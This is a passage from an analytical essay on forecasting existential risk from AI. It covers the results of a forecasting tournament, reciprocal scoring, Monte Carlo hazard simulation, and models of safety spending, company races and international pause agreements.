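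The results are most useful for comparing respondents. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so timelines account for only about 6 percent of the variation in risk estimates. Although 73 percent of respondents expected at least an even chance of AGI by 2035, the group's estimates of the risk that would follow ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

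### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. For four of those about AI progress, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
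|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But they aren't independent, because faster AI progress explains all of them. If they count as a single piece of evidence, they favour the experts by closer to 3 to 1. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote that many of his colleagues had dismissed recent progress as the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before.

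These results are evidence about when AGI will arrive much more than about how dangerous it would be. Suppose the superforecasters accepted their mistake and raised the chance of AGI by 2070 from 13 to 80 percent. Their figures, taken as risks from AI, imply an extinction risk by 2100 of 1 percent if AGI arrives by 2070 and about 0.11 percent if it does not. The overall risk would rise from 0.225 to 0.82 percent, still well below the experts' 2 percent. Earlier arrival would also leave more years for a catastrophe before 2100, which might raise the superforecasters' figure towards the 3 percent they gave for 2200.

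Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

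The Institute hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on any long-term risk. The next batch of questions, due in 2030, will again test forecasts of timing more than forecasts of danger. It includes whether Nick Bostrom will have said that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

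### Incoherent answers

Some tournament answers contradicted each other across dates, as did some in the survey by Grace and colleagues. One participant recalled teammates who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, and another who forecast that fewer than 100 humans would be born in the whole future. These are anecdotes, and such mistakes would not show in a median unless many people made them. Low effort is probably part of the cause, as is the difficulty of the scale, since people rarely have to tell 0.01 percent from 0.0001 percent.

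The wording of a question can greatly change estimates this small. When the Institute asked members of the public about extinction using odds instead of percentages, and with different example probabilities, their median estimate fell from 5 percent to about 1 in 15 million. An Institute employee expected a much weaker effect on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, and on experts, who already had opinions. A critic replied that the effect could still be large, because even a thousandth of the public's effect would be a factor of several hundred. The tournament's question materials also listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5 percent, which may have influenced the experts' estimate of 3 percent for extinction by 2100.

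Using the median matters as much as the wording. One superforecaster's opening estimate of extinction by 2030 was 21.9 percent. In a group of 88, that answer alone would make the mean about 0.25 percent, which is 2,500 times the group's final median. At least one other answer was exactly zero, which no later evidence could change. The median does not depend on how extreme these answers are, which limits the effect of careless answers but also of a forecaster who has noticed something real that the others missed.

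### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check in time

Forecasters on ordinary questions soon find out whether they were right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that normal tournaments are a poor fit for existential risk because the answers come decades later and good early signs are hard to find. A prize payable in 2100 would also do little to motivate forecasters.

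For dates after 2030, the Institute used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a personal forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, scoring higher the closer those predictions were. The reasoning is that careful people should reach similar answers from the same evidence, so predicting each other well is a sign of thinking well. Some evidence links this skill to accuracy on short-range questions, but there is none yet for long-range ones.

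High scorers gave lower risks in both groups. The best fifth of the superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088 percent instead of 0.38 percent, and the best fifth of the AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24 percent instead of 3 percent. Hadshar suggests giving their forecasts more weight if the scoring method tracks accuracy. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, while both groups predicted the experts' forecasts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community who have talked about forecasting for years, so they may know each other's opinions.

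The organisers also noticed that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for distant dates and ordinary ones for near dates, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The organisers read this as a sign that people indulge their beliefs when no result will embarrass them. That may be partly true, but someone who expects the danger to begin with a milestone in the 2030s should also give low figures for 2030 and high ones for 2100. The pattern is therefore not enough to tell a convenient belief from an expectation that the risk starts late.

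Dropout may also have affected the results. About 51 percent of the experts left the tournament early, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. One reader suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, including AI catastrophe.

### Whether the numbers can guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy, because there is no base rate from past events and no accepted theory from which to calculate the risk. They concluded that the estimates are personal judgements stated too precisely. The tournament supports part of this argument. Two groups of capable people studied the same material for months, but their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 still differed by a factor of 35, and no one can yet show which group judges such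 risks better.

Karger replied, in his interview with 80,000 Hours, that people in policy debates already disagree about these risks and that stating probabilities makes the disagreement easier to discuss. In the adversarial collaboration, for example, the numbers made it possible to see that sceptics and worriers agree about the chance of powerful AI by 2100 but differ by four centuries about when it will be in charge. Karger and colleagues also see more value in forecasts that help people plan one to five years ahead, where forecasters can still learn from the results.

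Some decisions don't need an accurate probability. The superforecasters' 0.01 percent by 2030 implies an expected loss of at least 80,000 lives, and the experts' 0.35 percent implies at least 2.8 million. Either loss would justify some spending. When the Institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons the largest share only when they divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world that was spending nothing on these risks.

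That agreement doesn't extend to rules that restrict development. A regulator that caps monthly risk has to decide whether a company is above the cap, and the same company could be far below it on the superforecasters' estimate and close to it on Samotsvety's. The policy would then depend on which forecasters the regulator used, and their track records so far give no reason to prefer either group.

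## Simulations that join timelines, risk and defences

Formulas become unwieldy when they have to account for chains of events, such as a warning that slows development the next year, which gives safety researchers more time and lowers the hazard in later years. A Monte Carlo simulation handles these chains by generating many possible futures month by month and counting how many end in catastrophe by each year.

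1. Draw the facts that hold for the whole run, such as how hard alignment is and how fast safety research works.
2. Draw the arrival date of the first milestone, for example the Automated Coder, from a timeline distribution.
3. Draw the length of each stage between milestones. Together with the arrival date, this gives the capability level in every month unless something interrupts development.
4. Compute the hazard for the current month from the capability level, the speed of progress and the stock of safety knowledge.
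5. Draw a random number to decide whether the catastrophe happens this month. If the month's hazard is h, the chance is 1 − e^(−h). If it happens, record the year and end the run.
6. If it doesn't, draw again to decide whether a warning shot occurs and whether people respond. A response can stop capability from rising for some months or speed up safety research.
7. Update capability and safety knowledge, move to the next month and return to step 4. Stop when the dangerous period ends.
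8. Repeat the whole process thousands of times. The dated risk forecast for a year is the share of runs in which the catastrophe has happened by the end of that year.

A shortcut for step 5 is to draw one number u uniformly between 0 and 1 at the start of the run and have the catastrophe happen when the cumulative hazard reaches −ln u. The run then survives a cumulative hazard of H only if u is below e^(−H), which happens with the required probability, e^(−H).

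### One run by hand

In this invented run, the Automated Coder arrives in January 2029. The first stage, from then until the Superhuman AI Researcher, takes eight months, and the second, from there to top-expert-dominating AI, takes six. Without safety research, the monthly hazard would be 0.03 in the first stage, 0.15 in the second and 0.01 during a pause. Safety knowledge starts at zero and grows by 0.05 a month, or 0.10 during a pause. At the end of May 2029, the run samples a warning shot and a response, a six-month pause.

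| Period | Development | Safety knowledge at the start | Hazard added | Cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–May 2029 | Earlier stage | 0 | 0.136 | 0.136 |
| June–November 2029 | Pause | 0.25 | 0.037 | 0.173 |
| December 2029–February 2030 | Rest of the earlier stage | 0.85 | 0.037 | 0.210 |
| March–August 2030 | Later stage | 1.00 | 0.293 | 0.503 |

The run's random number is 0.68, so the catastrophe occurs when the cumulative hazard reaches −ln 0.68, or 0.386. The cumulative hazard is 0.367 at the end of May 2030 and 0.415 at the end of June, so the run records a catastrophe in 2030.

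With the same draws but no response, the total would pass 0.386 in October 2029, so the pause delays this catastrophe by eight months but does not prevent it. The pause prevents a catastrophe only if the random number is between 0.478 and 0.605, so it lowers the risk on this path from 52.2 to 39.5 percent. Using the same random numbers for both policies lets a forecaster separate the catastrophes that a policy prevents from those it only postpones.

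### Correlations within a run

Each run of the simulation describes one complete world. In a run with a short takeoff, safety researchers have fewer months to learn, there are fewer chances for a warning, and any catastrophe comes earlier. The simulation produces these correlations, so the forecaster doesn't have to estimate them.

Correlations between the inputs themselves are different, because the forecaster has to put them in. Suppose the cumulative hazard would be 1.5 without safety research. Takeoff is equally likely to last six or 24 months, and a month of research is equally likely to add 0.02 or 0.08 to safety knowledge. If short takeoffs always come with weak research, perhaps because fast-improving AI is hard to study, the risks in the two possible worlds are 73.6 and 19.7 percent, which average 46.7. If the draws are independent, there are two further worlds with a risk of 60.5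 percent each, and the average is 53.6. (For simplicity, the example applies all the knowledge at once.)

A simulation can keep the correlations between survey answers by picking one respondent for each run and using all of that person's answers.

### Carlsmith's premises as a simulation

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project turned Carlsmith's six premises into an interactive model in 2023. Users enter their own probability for each premise or choose estimates from expert reviewers of Carlsmith's work. The model can also fit a distribution to the reviewers' answers on each premise, draw from the six distributions and multiply the results. The median reviewer's figures imply a 9.15 percent risk of existential catastrophe. In the fitted distribution, about one expert in ten would put the risk above 17 percent and one in 20 above 27 percent.

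MTAIR samples the probability of each premise independently, so it loses the correlations between each reviewer's answers. Its builders acknowledge that the true correlations are probably not zero. They also show that widening the uncertainty around Carlsmith's own figures lowers the median risk from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent but barely changes the mean.

Unusually, the model also lets users weigh Carlsmith's argument against broad considerations that don't depend on its details, such as the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe, or the way humans displaced less intelligent species. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended giving the argument and these considerations equal weight.

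MTAIR cannot produce a dated forecast by itself, because its calculation doesn't contain a deadline. Users are supposed to have one in mind. Someone who wants figures for 2035 and 2070 has to enter two sets of estimates, and the model doesn't make them consistent.

### Spending before an uncertain date

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a model centred on the AI timeline. A single funder starts with $4 billion and chooses how much to spend each year on safety research and on influence over AI developers. Unspent money grows. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. As preparedness increases, the chance that AGI goes well rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.

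For each possible arrival date, the model multiplies the probability that AGI arrives then by the chance of success given the preparation so far. It then adds up the products and finds the spending schedule that maximizes the total. This is close to the basic sum for a dated forecast, except that the model calculates conditional risk instead of taking it as an input. Later arrival is safer only to the extent that spending has improved preparation by then.

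The best schedules spend between 5 and 35 percent of the funder's capital a year during the 2020s, compared with the 1 to 3 percent that Cook and Corlouer estimated AI safety funders were spending. The effect of difficulty depends on the timeline:

| Median AGI arrival | Yearly spending if safety is easy | Yearly spending if safety is hard |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | about 25% | about 35% |
| 2040 | about 18% | about 8% |
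| 2050 | about 15% | about 5% |

The S-shape can explain the reversal. If safety is hard and AGI is far off, early spending achieves little, so the funder saves until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve. If AGI is close, the funder has no time to save.

The model also includes a type of warning shot called a fire alarm, in which the funder learns the date of AGI shortly before it arrives and can spend the remaining money. Being able to spend 10 percent of the money during a six-month alarm period raises the model's measure of success by 36 percent, and being able to spend 20 percent over a year raises it by 56 percent. These gains are probably too optimistic, because the modelled funder never misses a real alarm or mistakes a false one for real.

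*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models the same decision but reaches a very different answer. Even with an aggressive AGI timeline, its best spending rate never exceeds 5 percent a year. Its author says the model is wrong but may still be right "in the ways that matter". Both models favour spending faster if AGI is near. That result is more believable than the rates themselves, which can differ sevenfold.

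### Companies that race

Gan's two November papers add rivals to his model of a single developer, which has a monthly hazard and a growing stock of safety knowledge. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research. A catastrophe destroys all three companies' future profits, whichever company causes it. A company that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

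The paper asks how much cumulative hazard a month's delay has to remove before a company accepts it.

1. Under a common rule that binds all three companies, none loses ground to the others. A month's delay costs them only the interest on later profits, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent a month. Delay is worthwhile if it removes more than 0.0025 of cumulative hazard.
2. A company deciding alone bears the whole cost of its own delay but controls only a third of the hazard. The required reduction triples to 0.0075.
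3. A company that delays alone is also less likely to win the prize. Gan's figures add 0.075 for this, which brings the total to about 0.083, or 33 times the common rule's figure.

| Arrangement | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
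| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The top row is an assumption, because Gan set the strength of the race so that companies would spend 50 percent. The results are the gaps between the rows, which depend on how fast safety research works. With no learning, even a common rule wouldn't slow anyone down.

A single company's restraint achieves much less. If one company cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the other two slow only to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. Raising every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk to 54 percent, but in this model the benefit is partly offset because the companies respond by putting 75 percent of their computing power into capability research.

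The model starts when the Automated Coder arrives, so a dated forecast also needs a timeline for its arrival. Suppose the Automated Coder has a 40 percent chance of arriving at the start of 2028 and otherwise arrives after 2030. The risk by the end of 2030 is then 30 percent if companies race and about 19 percent under the common rule with a 12-month limit.

### Two countries and a pause

The common rule leaves out foreign competitors. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models a two-country race in which the follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying slows as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely. A leader that used only 0.06 percent of its computing power for capability research would lose its lead after about 14 months. To keep its lead with a constant share, it must use at least 0.85 percent, and the risk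 of a catastrophe from either country is then 72 percent rather than 6 percent.

A foreign rival can also reverse the effect of a domestic rule. If nobody else is developing AI, a cap on the leader's monthly hazard lowers the risk posed by its own AI from 75 to 65 percent. When the follower is racing, the same cap raises the combined risk from 80 to 97 percent, because it slows the leader late in the takeoff and lets the follower catch up at a dangerous capability level.

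If both countries pause for three years while continuing safety research, the combined risk falls to 2.3 percent. Each country still has a reason to cheat. Gan values an undetected secret advance at 3.2, cooperation at 2.5 for each country and an open race at 1.0.

1. Inspectors discover a secret advance at an average rate of m a month. The chance that they miss it for w months, the time the other country has to respond, is e^(−m×w).
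2. Cheating doesn't pay if e^(−m×w) × (3.2 − 1.0) is no more than 2.5 − 1.0. This requires m × w to be at least 0.383.
3. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating, so m can be at most 0.0556.
4. Both conditions hold only if w is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.9 months.

The time to respond to cheating shrinks during the pause because computing power keeps growing, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. In the example, a voluntary agreement stops working at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents an agreement from starting. By comparison, the AI Futures Project's Plan A would have the United States and China pause for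 five years.

Gan repeats the calculation with a 36-month takeoff. The last workable date moves only from month 18.9 to 19.1, but more danger remains after a pause.

| Combined risk of catastrophe | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 87% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

Most of the 10.3 percent comes from the follower, whose safety research Gan assumes is half as productive as the leader's. If the agreement also requires the follower to match the leader's safety research, the figure falls to 1.5 percent. The date is stable largely because Gan refits the model so that the follower still starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, and the date depends mainly on the catch-up time.

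The agreement calculation also doesn't use the simulated risks. It assumes a 10 percent risk if both countries pause and 40 percent if both race, whereas the simulation gives 2.3 percent and 80 percent. With the simulated figures, an agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that a country would rather keep waiting than restart its programme, so its threat to restart isn't credible.

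### What drives each result

| Model | Inputs that matter most | Main omission |
|---|---|---|
| MTAIR | Choice of reviewers; weight on outside considerations | Dates |
| Cook and Corlouer | AGI date; difficulty of safety; growth of the funder's money | Any delay between AGI and catastrophe |
| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | Value of being first; speed of safety research | Foreign rivals |
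| Gan, *Agreements Have a Clock* | Cost of monitoring; growth of computing power; whether the first country to finish makes both safe | Competition between companies |

None of these models runs all eight steps. Gan's papers simulate one fixed path for each policy instead of sampling many paths, and none of the four models lets a public warning shot change what companies or governments do.

The objective also matters. Bostrom, who counts only the interests of people alive today, often finds high risks of catastrophe worth accepting, while Gan's common rule calls for waiting nearly six years to reduce the risk to 6 percent.

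### One group's numbers in several papers

In all of Gan's papers, slower development with continued safety research removes most of the risk, but the papers don't independently confirm this result because they share a takeoff model. The model's key numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements about the length of takeoff, the risk at full speed (75 percent) and what regulation could achieve. The project also supplied the follower's 12-month catch-up time. If its staff are wrong about how much regulation would help, all the papers are wrong in the same direction.

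*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that Ryan Greenblatt also gives 75 percent for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. He co-authored Plan A, so his estimate is only weak corroboration. The paper also reports a case that uses Samotsvety's lower estimate of 25 percent. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, a drop of 21 points instead of 69.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is a better check because its model has a different structure. In that model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort towards speed and raises the risk. In Gan's model, each new company brings its own computing power, and the risk also rises, from 53 percent with two companies to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. I trust the direction of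 this effect, which both models support, more than Gan's percentages.

### False precision

With 10,000 runs, a simulated risk of 40 percent has a sampling error of about half a percentage point, and a million runs reduce it to about 0.05 points. This error measures only how closely the simulated risk matches the risk the model implies, so extra runs can't show whether the model's hazard should have been twice as high.

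Gan's papers have no sampling error, but their decimals can mislead in the same way. He says no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and strategic control, and that his dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The 18.9 months fall to 14.8 if a country needs one month to restart its programme, and to 10.8 if the leader would win 55 percent of control in a race instead of half. A fairer summary of the example would be "between zero and three years, depending mostly on the cost of monitoring".

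### What varying the inputs can show

A sensitivity analysis measures how a model's results change when its inputs change. It can show which inputs most need better evidence and which conclusions hold across those changes. In every case Gan reports, companies that race develop faster than a common rule would allow.

It can also show where a model breaks down. If takeoff takes less than about 13 months, no value of the prize makes companies choose the 50 percent research share that Gan assumes. The shortest of the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for takeoff is below 13 months, so a takeoff short enough to cause this failure is well within the plausible range.

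The results depend on what the modeller holds fixed. When Gan doubles the takeoff to 36 months and refits the strength of the race, companies still spend 50 percent on research and the risk is still 75 percent, because he refits it to match those two figures. When he keeps the strength of the race unchanged, companies spend 33 percent on research and the risk is 66 percent.

Changing one input at a time can even get the direction of an effect wrong. In Cook and Corlouer's results, harder safety problems call for more spending if AGI is expected around 2030 and less if it is expected around 2040. An analysis that varied only the difficulty would find one of these effects and miss the other. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a reader suggested drawing values for all the inputs at once, perhaps 100 or 1,000 times. This would reveal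 such interactions, but it would still require choosing a range for every input and deciding which inputs are correlated.

Varying some parts of a model does not test the parts that stay fixed. In Gan's model, for example, the risk that remains after a two-year mutual pause depends heavily on whether the first country to finish makes both countries safe. Changing the hazard or the computing power would not have revealed this, because it comes from a rule about when the danger ends. Gan found it by running the model under both versions of the rule. Forecasters can test other structural choices in the same way, but only those they have thought of.

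MTAIR's builders make a more modest case for modelling. They describe a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, in which a shared model focused the argument on specific assumptions and 20 of 22 organisations eventually backed the same plan. Disputes about AI risk are harder to settle this way, because two experts may give 15 and 80 percent for the same input, with no way to measure which is closer.

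The Forum discussion also covered a finding that the most intense effort should begin after the most likely date for AGI. One explanation was that the movement's resources were growing faster than the probability of AGI was falling. Another reader thought the finding was so counterintuitive that it might be a reason to reject the model.
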